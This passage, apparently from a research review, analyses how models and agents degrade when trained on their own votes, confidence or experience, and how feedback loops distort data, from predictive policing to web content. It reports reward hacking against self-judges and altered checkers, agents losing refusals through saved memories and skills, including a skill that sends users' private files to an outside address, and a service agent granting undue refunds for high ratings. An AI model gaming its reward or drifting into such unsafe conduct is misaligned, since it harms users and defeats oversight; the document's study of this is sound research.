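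Training on the vote repeats this effect. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, apply the usual formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty $\beta$ for moving away from the previous model. If the leading answer has probability $p$, the best next model gives it a probability $p'$ with

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 80%, 92% and 97% over three rounds. If that answer is wrong, the right one falls from 40% to 3%. These figures assume that each round's penalty is for moving away from the latest model. If the penalty were always for moving away from the original model, the leading answer would stop at 80%.

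### Early gains, then the same answer to everything

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tested this kind of reward on a Qwen2.5 mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. The model answered each problem 32 times and learned from its majority vote. They trained it separately on three sets of problems and tested it on other problems. In all three cases, its best score was about twice its score before training. With two of the training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the correct answers.

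The third set, DAPO, is harder and contains about 17,000 problems, mostly from competitions. The model's performance on it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while a model trained on correct answers kept improving gradually. The majority-vote reward suddenly rose when performance collapsed, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

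The formula for a single question doesn't explain this collapse. If every question kept its original leading answer, the model's accuracy would settle at the accuracy of its first vote, which is usually higher than that of a single attempt. The proof by He and colleagues that the model converges to its first preference assumes that the leading answers don't change. For accuracy to collapse, training on some questions has to change which answers lead on other questions. The model can make every vote unanimous simply by giving every question the same answer.

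Another of Shafayat and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They had the original model vote once on every problem and used the results as fixed labels for training. Training was much more stable, and the model did about as well as it had at the peak of the first method. Many of the fixed labels must have been wrong, but they differed from question to question, so a single answer could no longer match them all.

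They also found that correct answers to 1% of the problems were enough to show when to stop. Training only on the third of the problems with the strongest majorities, which could be selected without any correct answers, also prevented the collapse over three passes through the data. Pu and colleagues kept a vote-based reward stable by using a data gate to exclude questions without definite answers.

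Yu and colleagues think their two Qwen mathematics models stopped making useful gains after the third round because errors had accumulated in the pseudo-labels.

### What confidence rewards amplify

A model can also grade itself by using its own confidence as the reward instead of a vote. He et al. compared majority voting with four confidence rewards on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. All five methods improved the model at first and later made it worse. Better settings delayed the decline, but even with the most stable ones, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

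The way a model collapsed depended on how the reward measured confidence. One reward used the probability of the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a hundred-token response has a probability of 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two other rewards averaged the model's uncertainty over all the tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the model filled its answers with repetition.

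He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with a reward for confidence. Training changed the model's preferred answer from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. They conclude that such rewards work when a model's initial confidence matches correctness and fail when it doesn't.

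That conclusion needs qualifying because the size of the training set also mattered. Majority voting stayed stable over 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. In one experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which nearly all of the model's majority answers were wrong. The model became more certain of those wrong answers, yet its scores on two competition tests improved. Training on a wrong answer can apparently still strengthen a useful habit, such as working through a problem in steps.

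How long the gains lasted depended heavily on the starting model. Seven models trained on their own majority votes under deliberately aggressive settings collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers. Seven models are a small sample, but the result suggests that both kinds of training rely on the same learned prior.

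### When checking is easier than answering

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but checking 83 × 97 takes very little. If a model can recognise good answers better than it can produce them, its own judgement can be a useful training signal. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measures this difference, the generation–verification gap, by how much a model's results improve when it filters its own answers.

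Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly. When it checks its work, it accepts 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it keeps 32 right and 12 wrong, so 73% of the answers it keeps are correct. If it accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the figure would stay at 40%. If it accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, filtering would make the training data worse.

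The last case does occur. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a Qwen1.5 model with 14 billion parameters had a relative gap of −6.1% when it gave a multiple-choice verdict on each answer, and +1.8% when it reasoned before giving a verdict. The version with 7 billion parameters had a positive gap with every method compared, so a larger model isn't always a better judge of its own work.

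*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) explains how a model can benefit from its own judgement without learning any new facts. It uses the term sharpening for any process that shifts a model towards the responses it rates most highly. The model may have hidden knowledge, meaning that its ratings are informative but finding a highly rated response would take a lot of computation.

For example, suppose a model rates each response by the probability that it would give that whole response. It starts 60% of its responses with "A" and 40% with "B". After "A" it chooses between two endings with equal probability, but after "B" it always continues in the same way. The response starting with "B" is the most likely, at 40%, while the other two have 30% each. If the model always picks the most likely next word, it starts with "A" and never gives the "B" response. Sampling many complete responses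 would find this higher-rated response, and training on it lets the model produce it directly.

Sharpening can therefore turn extra computation into better performance, but only where high ratings go with good answers.

He and colleagues also tested self-checking on Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression and then judged whether it was correct. This worked much better than rewarding confidence. The reward's accuracy fell at around step 200, apparently because the model was exploiting its own checking, but then recovered. A version already trained to follow instructions started above 60% and finished above 80%. He and colleagues class this as an external reward, although the model being trained did the checking. Self-checking worked because arithmetic is easier to check than to plan, so the result may not carry over to essays.

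### Improvement from random rewards

In 2025 Shao and colleagues reported that a Qwen2.5 mathematics model improved even when its rewards were random. According to Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies, random rewards raised the model's score on a standard test by 21.4 percentage points, while rewards based on correct answers raised it by 29.1. Rewards for the right format and even for wrong answers also helped some Qwen models.

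It is puzzling that a model can improve when trained with random rewards, because these strengthen right and wrong answers equally often. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, these effects cancel out on average. The information that made the model better must already have been in the model, its prompts or the training method.

Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, a feature of the training method that stops rewarding changes to a token's probability beyond a set limit, often 20%. With that limit, a token at 1% gets little help beyond 1.2%, while a token at 90% never meets the upper limit because its probability can't reach 108%. Clipping may therefore favour what the model already tends to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, argues instead that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the output is. On this account, accurate models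 benefit more because they produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to strengthen.

Another possibility is that the models had seen the test problems before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning. If so, part of the improvement comes from recall.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated problems, which memorised answers can't fully explain. They used saved copies of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from different stages of its training. One copy came from the end of pretraining on mostly web text. The other had trained on a further 5 billion tokens from a curated mixture with more task-focused data. Both learned from exactly the same responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination:

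| Source of the responses | Model that learned | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The two copies were rewarded for the same mistakes, so the number of mistakes can't explain why the later copy gained more. The curated text had evidently given it abilities that it did not yet use reliably. The prompt also mattered. When a still later copy trained on questions made of random tokens, its score rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5% if the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never got above 23% without that instruction.

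The best runs give too favourable an impression. Finding out which of the 16 runs reached 80% requires the correct answers, so choosing that run brings back the information that the random reward left out. The average gains are much smaller, and they are a fairer measure of what happens without a check.

These results make it harder to interpret experiments in which a model trains on its own judgements. If a random reward would have produced much of the same improvement, the judgements contributed little. A comparison with random rewards on the same starting model would help to show how much they contributed. It would ideally cover several model families, because Qwen responds unusually well to random rewards.

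### Language models as judges

Essays and advice have no final answer to vote on, so developers often ask a language model to score them. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had a model write several responses to each request and score them, then trained it to prefer the ones it had scored highest. Over three rounds, the model got better at following instructions and at judging responses. Its responses also became much longer, and the main comparison of their quality used another language model, GPT-4, as the judge. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore reflect a preference that the two models shared.

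Models also tend to favour their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that GPT-4 and Llama 2 scored their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text. In a self-rewarding loop, this preference would make the next model's output more like the current model's, whether or not that was an improvement.

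Yu and colleagues tested nine judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them about which response was better. Without further guidance, the judges' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%. Several scored below 50%, so these features misled them more often than not. GPT-4o Mini chose correctly in only 24% of the length examples.

Every judge improved when given a written rubric of what a good response should contain, and their averages rose to between 64% and 84%. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B did best, rising from 50% to 84%. Each type of bias had only 50 examples, and these were hard cases, so the figures don't show how often judges go wrong in ordinary use. The size of the improvement is still good evidence that judges do better with explicit criteria. However, a rubric is prior knowledge, and someone has to decide what to put in it.

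Training a policy against a judge can also expose errors in the judge that an ordinary test would miss. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which the response was only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted such responses 81% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 15%. When a model trained against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Adding judges may help less than expected, because they make similar mistakes. In one study, the votes of nine leading models carried only about as much information as two independent votes.

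### How wrong can an outside checker be?

Outside checkers make mistakes as well. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer but reject roughly 7% to 14% of right ones, often because of notation. Tests for computer programs more often make the opposite mistake of accepting faulty code.

Let $a$ be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and $b$ the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer earns an average reward of $1-b$ and a wrong one earns $a$. The difference between them is

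$$J=1-a-b.$$

If the errors are random, training moves the model toward the right answers when $J$ is positive, toward the wrong ones when it is negative, and in neither direction when it is zero. The checker in the earlier example accepted 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so its $J$ is 0.6. Filtering also improves the training data exactly when $J>0$.

According to Gupta and Joshi, Rad and colleagues' experiments on code generation agree with this theory, except that the kind of error also matters. With $J=0.3$, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of faulty ones. It scored 20.8 with no grading errors.

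Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards, but there is no single safe error rate. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives $J=0.2$, and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters still rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed when only 30% were reversed. The effect also depends on how the errors are distributed. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing all the rewards for up to 15% of questions lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of the rewards individually lowered them by 3 to 5.

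Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues altered a checker so that it also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was unaltered. When the checker instead accepted wrong answers that started with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because using it earned the model too little extra reward.

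A model that grades its own answers is likely to make this dangerous kind of error, because its grading mistakes depend on what it has written and training can repeat any wrong answers it accepts. Its ability to grade answers can also fail to keep up with its ability to write them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without access to correct answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

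## What happens when a system in use learns from data its own actions produce?

A system's data can be misleading even when every record is correct, if the system's own decisions determine which outcomes get recorded. A bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan, and an employer finds out how well someone works only after hiring them. Their records of these outcomes therefore cover only the applicants they accepted.

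### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this feedback in software that tells police where to patrol. Their simplest model has one officer and two districts, A and B. Each day the officer goes to one district, chosen at random with probability proportional to its number of recorded crimes. If the officer sees a crime there, it is added to that district's record. The districts have the same crime rate, so the officer is equally likely to see a crime in either.

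This is a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability in which someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour. Suppose $a$ of the $n$ crimes on record are from A, a share of $s=a/n$. The next recorded crime will be from A with probability $s$, so A's expected share afterwards is

$$s\cdot\frac{a+1}{n+1}+(1-s)\cdot\frac{a}{n+1}=\frac{a+s}{n+1}=s.$$

The share therefore does not tend to move towards one half. Each new record also changes the share less than the one before, so the share eventually settles, but at a value that depends on chance in the early records. If each district starts with one record, all splits are equally likely in the long run, and there is a one in five chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. Starting with 100 records each usually keeps the final split within 7 points of even. But if the records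 start at 60 to 40 because of some past bias, A will get 60% of the patrols on average, however long the process runs. If an officer instead chose districts by tossing a coin, the new records would soon show equal crime.

If one district has slightly more crime, the final split of patrols is no longer arbitrary, but it is more extreme. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime. With crime rates of 10% in district A and 11% in district B, B should therefore get about 52% of patrols, but in their model it eventually gets all of them.

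This result doesn't give the speed of the process, which can be extremely slow if records never expire. Ignoring chance, B's records grow as the 1.1th power of A's. To go from an even start to 90% for B, A's records would have to grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. Discarding old records makes the process much faster. A simulation of two Oakland districts, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, discarded 1% of the records each round, and the patrols converged on the busier district over 1,000 days.

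Residents' reports reduce the problem because they don't depend on where the officer goes. If reports are accurate and count as much as the officer's discoveries, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives about 60% of the patrols to the Oakland district with 56.7% of the crime. The error is fairly small, but the calculation assumes that people in both districts report crime equally reliably.

### A correction that discards records

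Ensign and colleagues propose keeping each discovery with a probability equal to the other district's share of the patrols. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the software keeps one in ten of the crimes discovered there and nine in ten of those discovered in B. With crime rates $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, new records then arrive at rates proportional to

$$0.9\times\lambda_A\times0.1\quad\text{and}\quad0.1\times\lambda_B\times0.9.$$

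The patrol shares cancel, so the new records reflect the true ratio of crime. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people they were more likely to interview.

Police could apply this filter without changing the prediction software. Ensign and colleagues tested it in year-long simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, using Oakland data. Without the filter, patrols varied widely from run to run and did not approach the right split. With it, they still fluctuated, but around the right split. Some fluctuation is unavoidable because the filter discards so much data. When patrols are split 90–10 between two areas with equal crime, it discards 82% of the discoveries.

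The filter also can't provide information about a district that nobody patrols, which is another failure of coverage in Schaul's sense. A more fundamental problem is that it relies on officers discovering crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they make arrests for drug use in one district and ignore it in another, the filtered records will still be biased. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may fail in such cases, and they tested it on only two districts at a time.

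### When a prediction changes the outcome

In the urn model, patrols affect which crimes the police see but not how many occur. Some predictions also change the outcome. For example, a bank that predicts more defaults may charge higher interest, which makes it harder for borrowers to repay. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of this effect.

Let $\theta$ be the default rate that the bank predicts, in percent, and suppose the actual rate averages $10+e\theta$. The number $e$ measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. Each year the bank retrains to minimise its squared error on the previous year's data, so its new prediction is the previous year's average:

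$$\theta_{t+1}=10+e\,\theta_t.$$

With $e=0.5$ and a first prediction of zero, the later predictions are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75. The distance from 20, where the prediction matches the outcome, halves every year. With $e=1.2$, the predictions are 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, 74.4 and 99.3. The prediction would match the outcome only at −50, which is impossible for a default rate, and the distance from that point grows by a factor of 1.2 every year.

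A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues' condition for reaching such a point involves three quantities. Let $\varepsilon$ limit how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, let $\gamma$ be the minimum curvature of the loss, and let $\beta$ limit how fast the slope of the loss changes with the model or the data. Retraining is certain to converge to a single stable point if

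$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

For squared error, $\gamma=\beta$, so the condition is $\varepsilon<1$. In the bank example, $\varepsilon$ is the size of $e$, so the condition holds when $\varepsilon=0.5$ and fails when $\varepsilon=1.2$. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends such guarantees to more problems using online learning methods, which update as new data arrive.

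*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) reviews work that extends the idea of stability to generative models. This work reaches the familiar result that retraining can avoid collapse if the share of synthetic data is low enough.

A stable point isn't always a good one, though. With $e=0.5$, the bank's prediction of 20% is accurate, but the default rate would be only 10% if the prediction had no effect. With $e=1.2$ and a default rate that can't exceed 100%, predicting that everyone will default is stable and accurate.

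The stable prediction may not have the smallest error. Suppose $e=0.5$ and the variance of the default rate equals the prediction. If the bank predicts the stable value of 20, the average squared error is 20. If it predicts 18, the outcome averages 19, so the average squared error is $1^2+18=19$. The bank would have a smaller error if it stayed at 18, but retraining would move its prediction to 19 and then towards 20.

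### Recommendations and labels

Recommender systems select what people see, which can change what they like. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated users who chose items partly because a system had recommended them. When the system trained on those choices, users' behaviour became more alike, but the users were no better off. In a simulation, researchers know what each user really likes, which they can't learn from a real service's click data, but they can't measure how large the effect is on real people.

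One cause of such narrowing is that the system recommends whatever the user is most likely to click on. If someone watches dramas 70% of the time and documentaries 30% of the time, a drama is the best guess for every place in the list. A list of only dramas therefore maximises the expected number of clicks, but the next round of data will contain no documentaries.

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied the same problem in models that label data. Suppose some people tag their photos by hand and others use a model, and the model's next version trains on all the tags. Some photos show women who could be either doctors or nurses, and people tag two thirds of them as nurses. The most accurate classifier tags them all "nurse" and is right two thirds of the time. If it tags nine new photos for every one that people tag, the share of these photos tagged "nurse" rises towards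 97%.

A classifier that tagged a random two thirds of these photos as nurses would keep the share constant. But it would classify only five in nine photos correctly, so keeping the share stable this way makes the classifier less accurate.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far such a bias can grow. In each round, people label $m$ new examples and the model labels $k$. Let $\delta$ be the most by which any version of the model exaggerates the bias in its own training data, and let $b$ be the extra bias that builds up in those data. In the long run and in the worst case,

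$$b=\frac{k}{m+k}(b+\delta),$$

because the human labels add no extra bias. Solving this gives $b=k\delta/m$, so the model's total extra bias is

$$b+\delta=\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

The limit on the bias is $2\delta$ if people label half of the new data and $10\delta$ if they label a tenth. As long as people keep labeling a fixed share of the new data, the bias stays bounded however many rounds there are. The proof assumes that the model affects only the labels, so it doesn't cover a recommender that also changes which examples appear.

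The experiments broadly fit this theory. Bias remained stable in a classifier of small photographs, though retraining added some bias as it improved accuracy. Gender bias grew substantially in a system that labelled people's roles in pictures, which exaggerated the bias heavily from the start. Toxicity and repetition both increased in language models that continued toxic prompts, and increased much more with beam search, the method in Shumailov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, than with random sampling.

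### How much of the web machines have written

All these results depend on how many contributions come from humans and how many from machines. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) provide the best available estimate for the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. In the last snapshot, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. This is a share of pages rather than words, and it covers both old and new pages.

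Programs that detect machine-written text make mistakes, so the share of pages they flag can be misleading. If a detector catches a share $u$ of machine-written pages and wrongly flags a share $v$ of the others, the true share $p$ and the flagged share $f$ satisfy

$$f=pu+(1-p)v,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{f-v}{u-v}.$$

For example, if a detector catches 80% of machine-written pages, wrongly flags 5% of the rest and flags 10% of pages overall, the true share of machine-written pages is about 6.7%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction with two detectors, letting the error rates vary with features such as language and type of site. They estimated false alarms from pages archived before 2022, when language models had written very little of the web, and $u$ from texts of known origin. The estimate of $u$ is probably the less reliable of the two, since detectors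 may do worse on machine-written web pages that people have edited or that newer models wrote.

The growth is uneven. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and major institutions, and 27.5% on the least connected, which include small businesses and personal sites. The pattern was similar in a study of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which, according to Visokay and colleagues, detected AI use in about 9% of articles, mostly in small local papers.

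Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of machine-written pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since. But the marketing company Graphite found that the machine-written share of newly published English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026.

Both could be right. Even if the share of machine-written pages among new ones stays constant, the total still rises as new pages replace old ones, though it wouldn't normally rise faster. Pages may now be turning over more quickly, or the extra growth may come from pages that Graphite didn't count, such as business sites or text in other languages. The Pew Research Center also measured the web as a whole, but it covered only English pages and reported one detector's flags without correcting for the detector's errors.

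If a model's own labels made up 24% of new training data, Taori and Hashimoto's limit would be about $1.3\delta$. This is only a rough guide to the danger, because many different models produce web text and developers filter the data they collect.

### Agents that update themselves

A language-model agent carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor, and some agents change themselves in response to experience. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied four ways this can happen. An agent can update its weights, save lessons in a memory, create or adopt tools, or change its workflow (the sequence of steps it uses for a task). The paper calls harmful changes that nobody intended "misevolution".

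These are some of their before-and-after results, along with what happened when they tried a simple fix:

| What changed | System | Measure | Before | After | With fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute Zero, general 7B model | safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Weights | Absolute Zero, coding 7B model | refusals to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% | – |
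| Memory | SE-Agent, a coding agent | refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | AFlow, which optimises workflows | refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Extra safety training helped the general Absolute Zero model. Instructing SE-Agent to treat memories as references and decide independently also helped, as did instructing AFlow to consider safety when combining answers. None of these fixes restored the original level of safety.

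The programs that the Absolute Zero models wrote for themselves had no explicitly harmful content, yet the coding model almost stopped refusing requests for malicious code. But there was no comparison model trained on a similar amount of human-written programming work. Qi and colleagues had already found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when users don't intend it to. So the results show that this kind of self-training can weaken refusals, but not that it weakens them more than other training does.

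Another system, SEAgent, learned to operate a computer from tasks of increasing difficulty. After this training, it completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of tests, up from 39.5%. The rate rose from 18% to 71% in tests with phishing websites but fell from 44% to 13% in those with captchas. The ten categories had only 140 test cases in total, so the overall increase is better evidence than the changes in individual categories.

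SE-Agent worked on 50 programming problems over three rounds and summarised strategies from them. With those summaries in its prompt, it refused far fewer harmful requests, and the share it successfully completed rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although its weights never changed.

The AFlow result had a different cause. The improved workflow produced three answers and chose among them. In one case, it chose code that contacted a malicious server over code that only printed a message, apparently because the harmful version was more complete. Choosing for quality can therefore make harmful output worse unless safety is also a criterion.

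Shao and colleagues' results on tools don't measure drift in the same way, because there is no earlier, safer version for comparison. Agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of tests on average. When agents considered adopting outside software with hidden malicious code, the best of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. An explicit instruction to check for safety raised this to 69%, so the agents could evidently recognise many of the dangers but didn't look for them by default.

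### Memories of harmless tasks

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested memory more systematically. Seven models collected experience only from harmless web and household tasks, then were given harmful requests. Every model became less safe on all three tests. In one web-browsing test, GPT-4o completed 37% of harmful requests without memories and 50% with them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 17% to 23%.

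Longer prompts can also change a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. In the version where agents kept adding memories as they worked, GPT-4o completed 51% of harmful requests with memories and 38% with the extra instructions. This is strong evidence that the content of the memories mattered. The memories were all about how to complete tasks, and none included an example of when to refuse.

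Adding memories of refusals largely prevented the decline in safety, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. This is another problem of coverage, because an agent with only successes in memory has no examples of when to refuse, while many stored refusals may lead it to refuse too often.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a bad lesson can affect later users who ask for nothing harmful. For example, someone asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard procedure. Much later, someone else asks for the standard setup, and the agent sends their files too.

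Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving skills. They erased everything between tasks except the saved skills, so any later harm had to come from those skills. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a new session of harmless tasks. The average rate of harm was 13.1%, compared with 1.5% when the agents had learned from harmless tasks alone.

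This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' results because the tests were different. Harmless experience made agents more willing to carry out harmful requests, but it rarely led them to do harm without being asked. Mao and colleagues' agents all used the same language model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the figures may not apply to other models.

They then tried a safeguard, SafeEvolve, which removes unsafe steps when an agent saves a skill and takes risk into account when the agent retrieves one. They tested it on one agent, OpenClaw, with two methods of saving skills:

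| Safeguard | Harm in new session | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve with checks on usefulness | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| Same controls, judged only by usefulness | 8.0% | 72.0% |

Surprisingly, the version in the last row, which received no information about safety, still prevented most of the harm and completed more harmless tasks than any other version. Much of SafeEvolve's benefit may therefore come simply from pruning and ranking skills. Adding the safety checks reduced harm further, but the system then completed considerably fewer tasks.

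### Changes in behaviour and claims about goals

Shao and colleagues hypothesize that repeated feedback may strengthen an agent's tendency to pursue its task and neglect safety. These experiments measure what agents refuse and what they complete, but not their goals.

An agent may complete more harmful requests because it has become more competent, rather than more willing. Zhao and colleagues examined cases that changed from safe to unsafe when they gave the agent memories. In the household tests, between 18% and 39% of these changes, depending on the model, happened mainly because the memories helped the agent produce output in the right format. In these cases, the agent had previously failed at the harmful task for technical reasons, so its earlier "safe" result was partly due to incompetence.

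New goals are also not needed to explain one of Shao and colleagues' examples. A simulated customer-service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It soon began to offer refunds too readily. The agent could have been following a precedent in its prompt, as language models often do, without any lasting desire for high ratings. In related tests with 40 hand-written sets of past experiences, leading models acted against the interests of users or businesses in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without those experiences.

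How developers can repair an agent depends on whether its memory or its weights have changed. If only its memory has changed, deleting the harmful entries should remove their effect, because the weights are the same as before. If the weights have changed, there is no separate entry to delete, so developers can either return to an earlier version and lose what the agent has learned since, or train it again. In Shao and colleagues' test of retraining, the general Absolute Zero model regained 3.25 of the 4.5 percentage points of safety it had lost.

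## Must prior knowledge be engineered, or can it be learned?

The caution that Shao and colleagues' agents partly lost was a learned prior, which developers had trained into the models rather than written as rules. Researchers have argued for decades about how far learning can replace knowledge that people build in by hand. The best-known case for learning is a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning.

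### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the task. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, search combined with self-play had similar success in Go. Statistical models of speech beat systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced methods that used features designed by people.

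Sutton sees one pattern in all of this. Built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from search and learning on a larger scale. His explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Suppose hand-built knowledge is worth a tenfold increase in computing power, and the computing power that a fixed budget buys doubles every two years. A program without the knowledge then catches up in

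$$2\log_2 10\approx 6.6\text{ years.}$$

This assumes that the program with built-in knowledge gains nothing from cheaper computing. If it gained as much as its rival, it would stay ahead forever. So Sutton's argument also depends on his claim that hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a method and make it harder to scale. The historical examples support that claim but don't show that it holds for every kind of built-in knowledge.

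Sutton's second argument doesn't depend on the price of computing. He says the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so people should stop looking for simple ways to build in space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, and should build in only methods that can discover such things. But he also notes that modern vision networks, one of his success stories, use convolution. Convolution applies the same pattern detector everywhere in an image, which builds in a symmetry, one of the things he says to leave out.

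### Where the human work goes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He also used convolution as an example, and predicted that a network that had to learn the symmetry built into convolution would take many orders of magnitude more computation to train.

Brooks argues that learning moves human work elsewhere instead of removing it. One vision network mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would not make this mistake, because stop signs are red and people recognise red in almost any light. Engineers could build that ability into the network, or they could collect a huge training set whose labels teach it. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to count only the built-in ability as human knowledge. People also design the network, the training procedure and the chips, and he thinks a fair comparison would count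 everything each approach requires.

He also doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper. Some chip designers were reporting that the doubling time for a single chip's computing power was going from one year to twenty. In the example above, that would lengthen the catching-up time from about 3 years to 66. Companies have since kept computing power growing by buying far more chips, which supports his complaint about cost.

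His prediction about convolution was wrong. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a transformer with very little built-in knowledge of images. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million images, but better when trained on 300 million. It also needed less computing power to train than the best convolutional networks. The built-in symmetry therefore helped when data were scarce but was unnecessary when there was enough data.

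Brooks is right that labels contain human knowledge, but in practice labelling takes less understanding than writing rules. Anyone who recognises a stop sign can label one, whereas an engineer has to understand how colour constancy works to build it in.

### From human data to experience

*The Bitter Lesson* objects to knowledge that people write into a system by hand. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, extend the objection to systems that learn mainly from human text. They argue that good human data are running out, and that such data can't contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered. An agent trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Moving beyond each view required experiments, and Silver and Sutton say that an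 agent without contact with the world becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

Their remedy is experience, the data an agent gets by acting and observing the results. They want agents to keep learning over months or years, with rewards based on the consequences of their actions. If an expert scores a cake recipe just by reading it, the score is a prejudgement, and the agent can't find good recipes that the expert fails to appreciate. People can still provide grounded rewards if they judge results, as a user does by eating the cake and reporting how it tasted.

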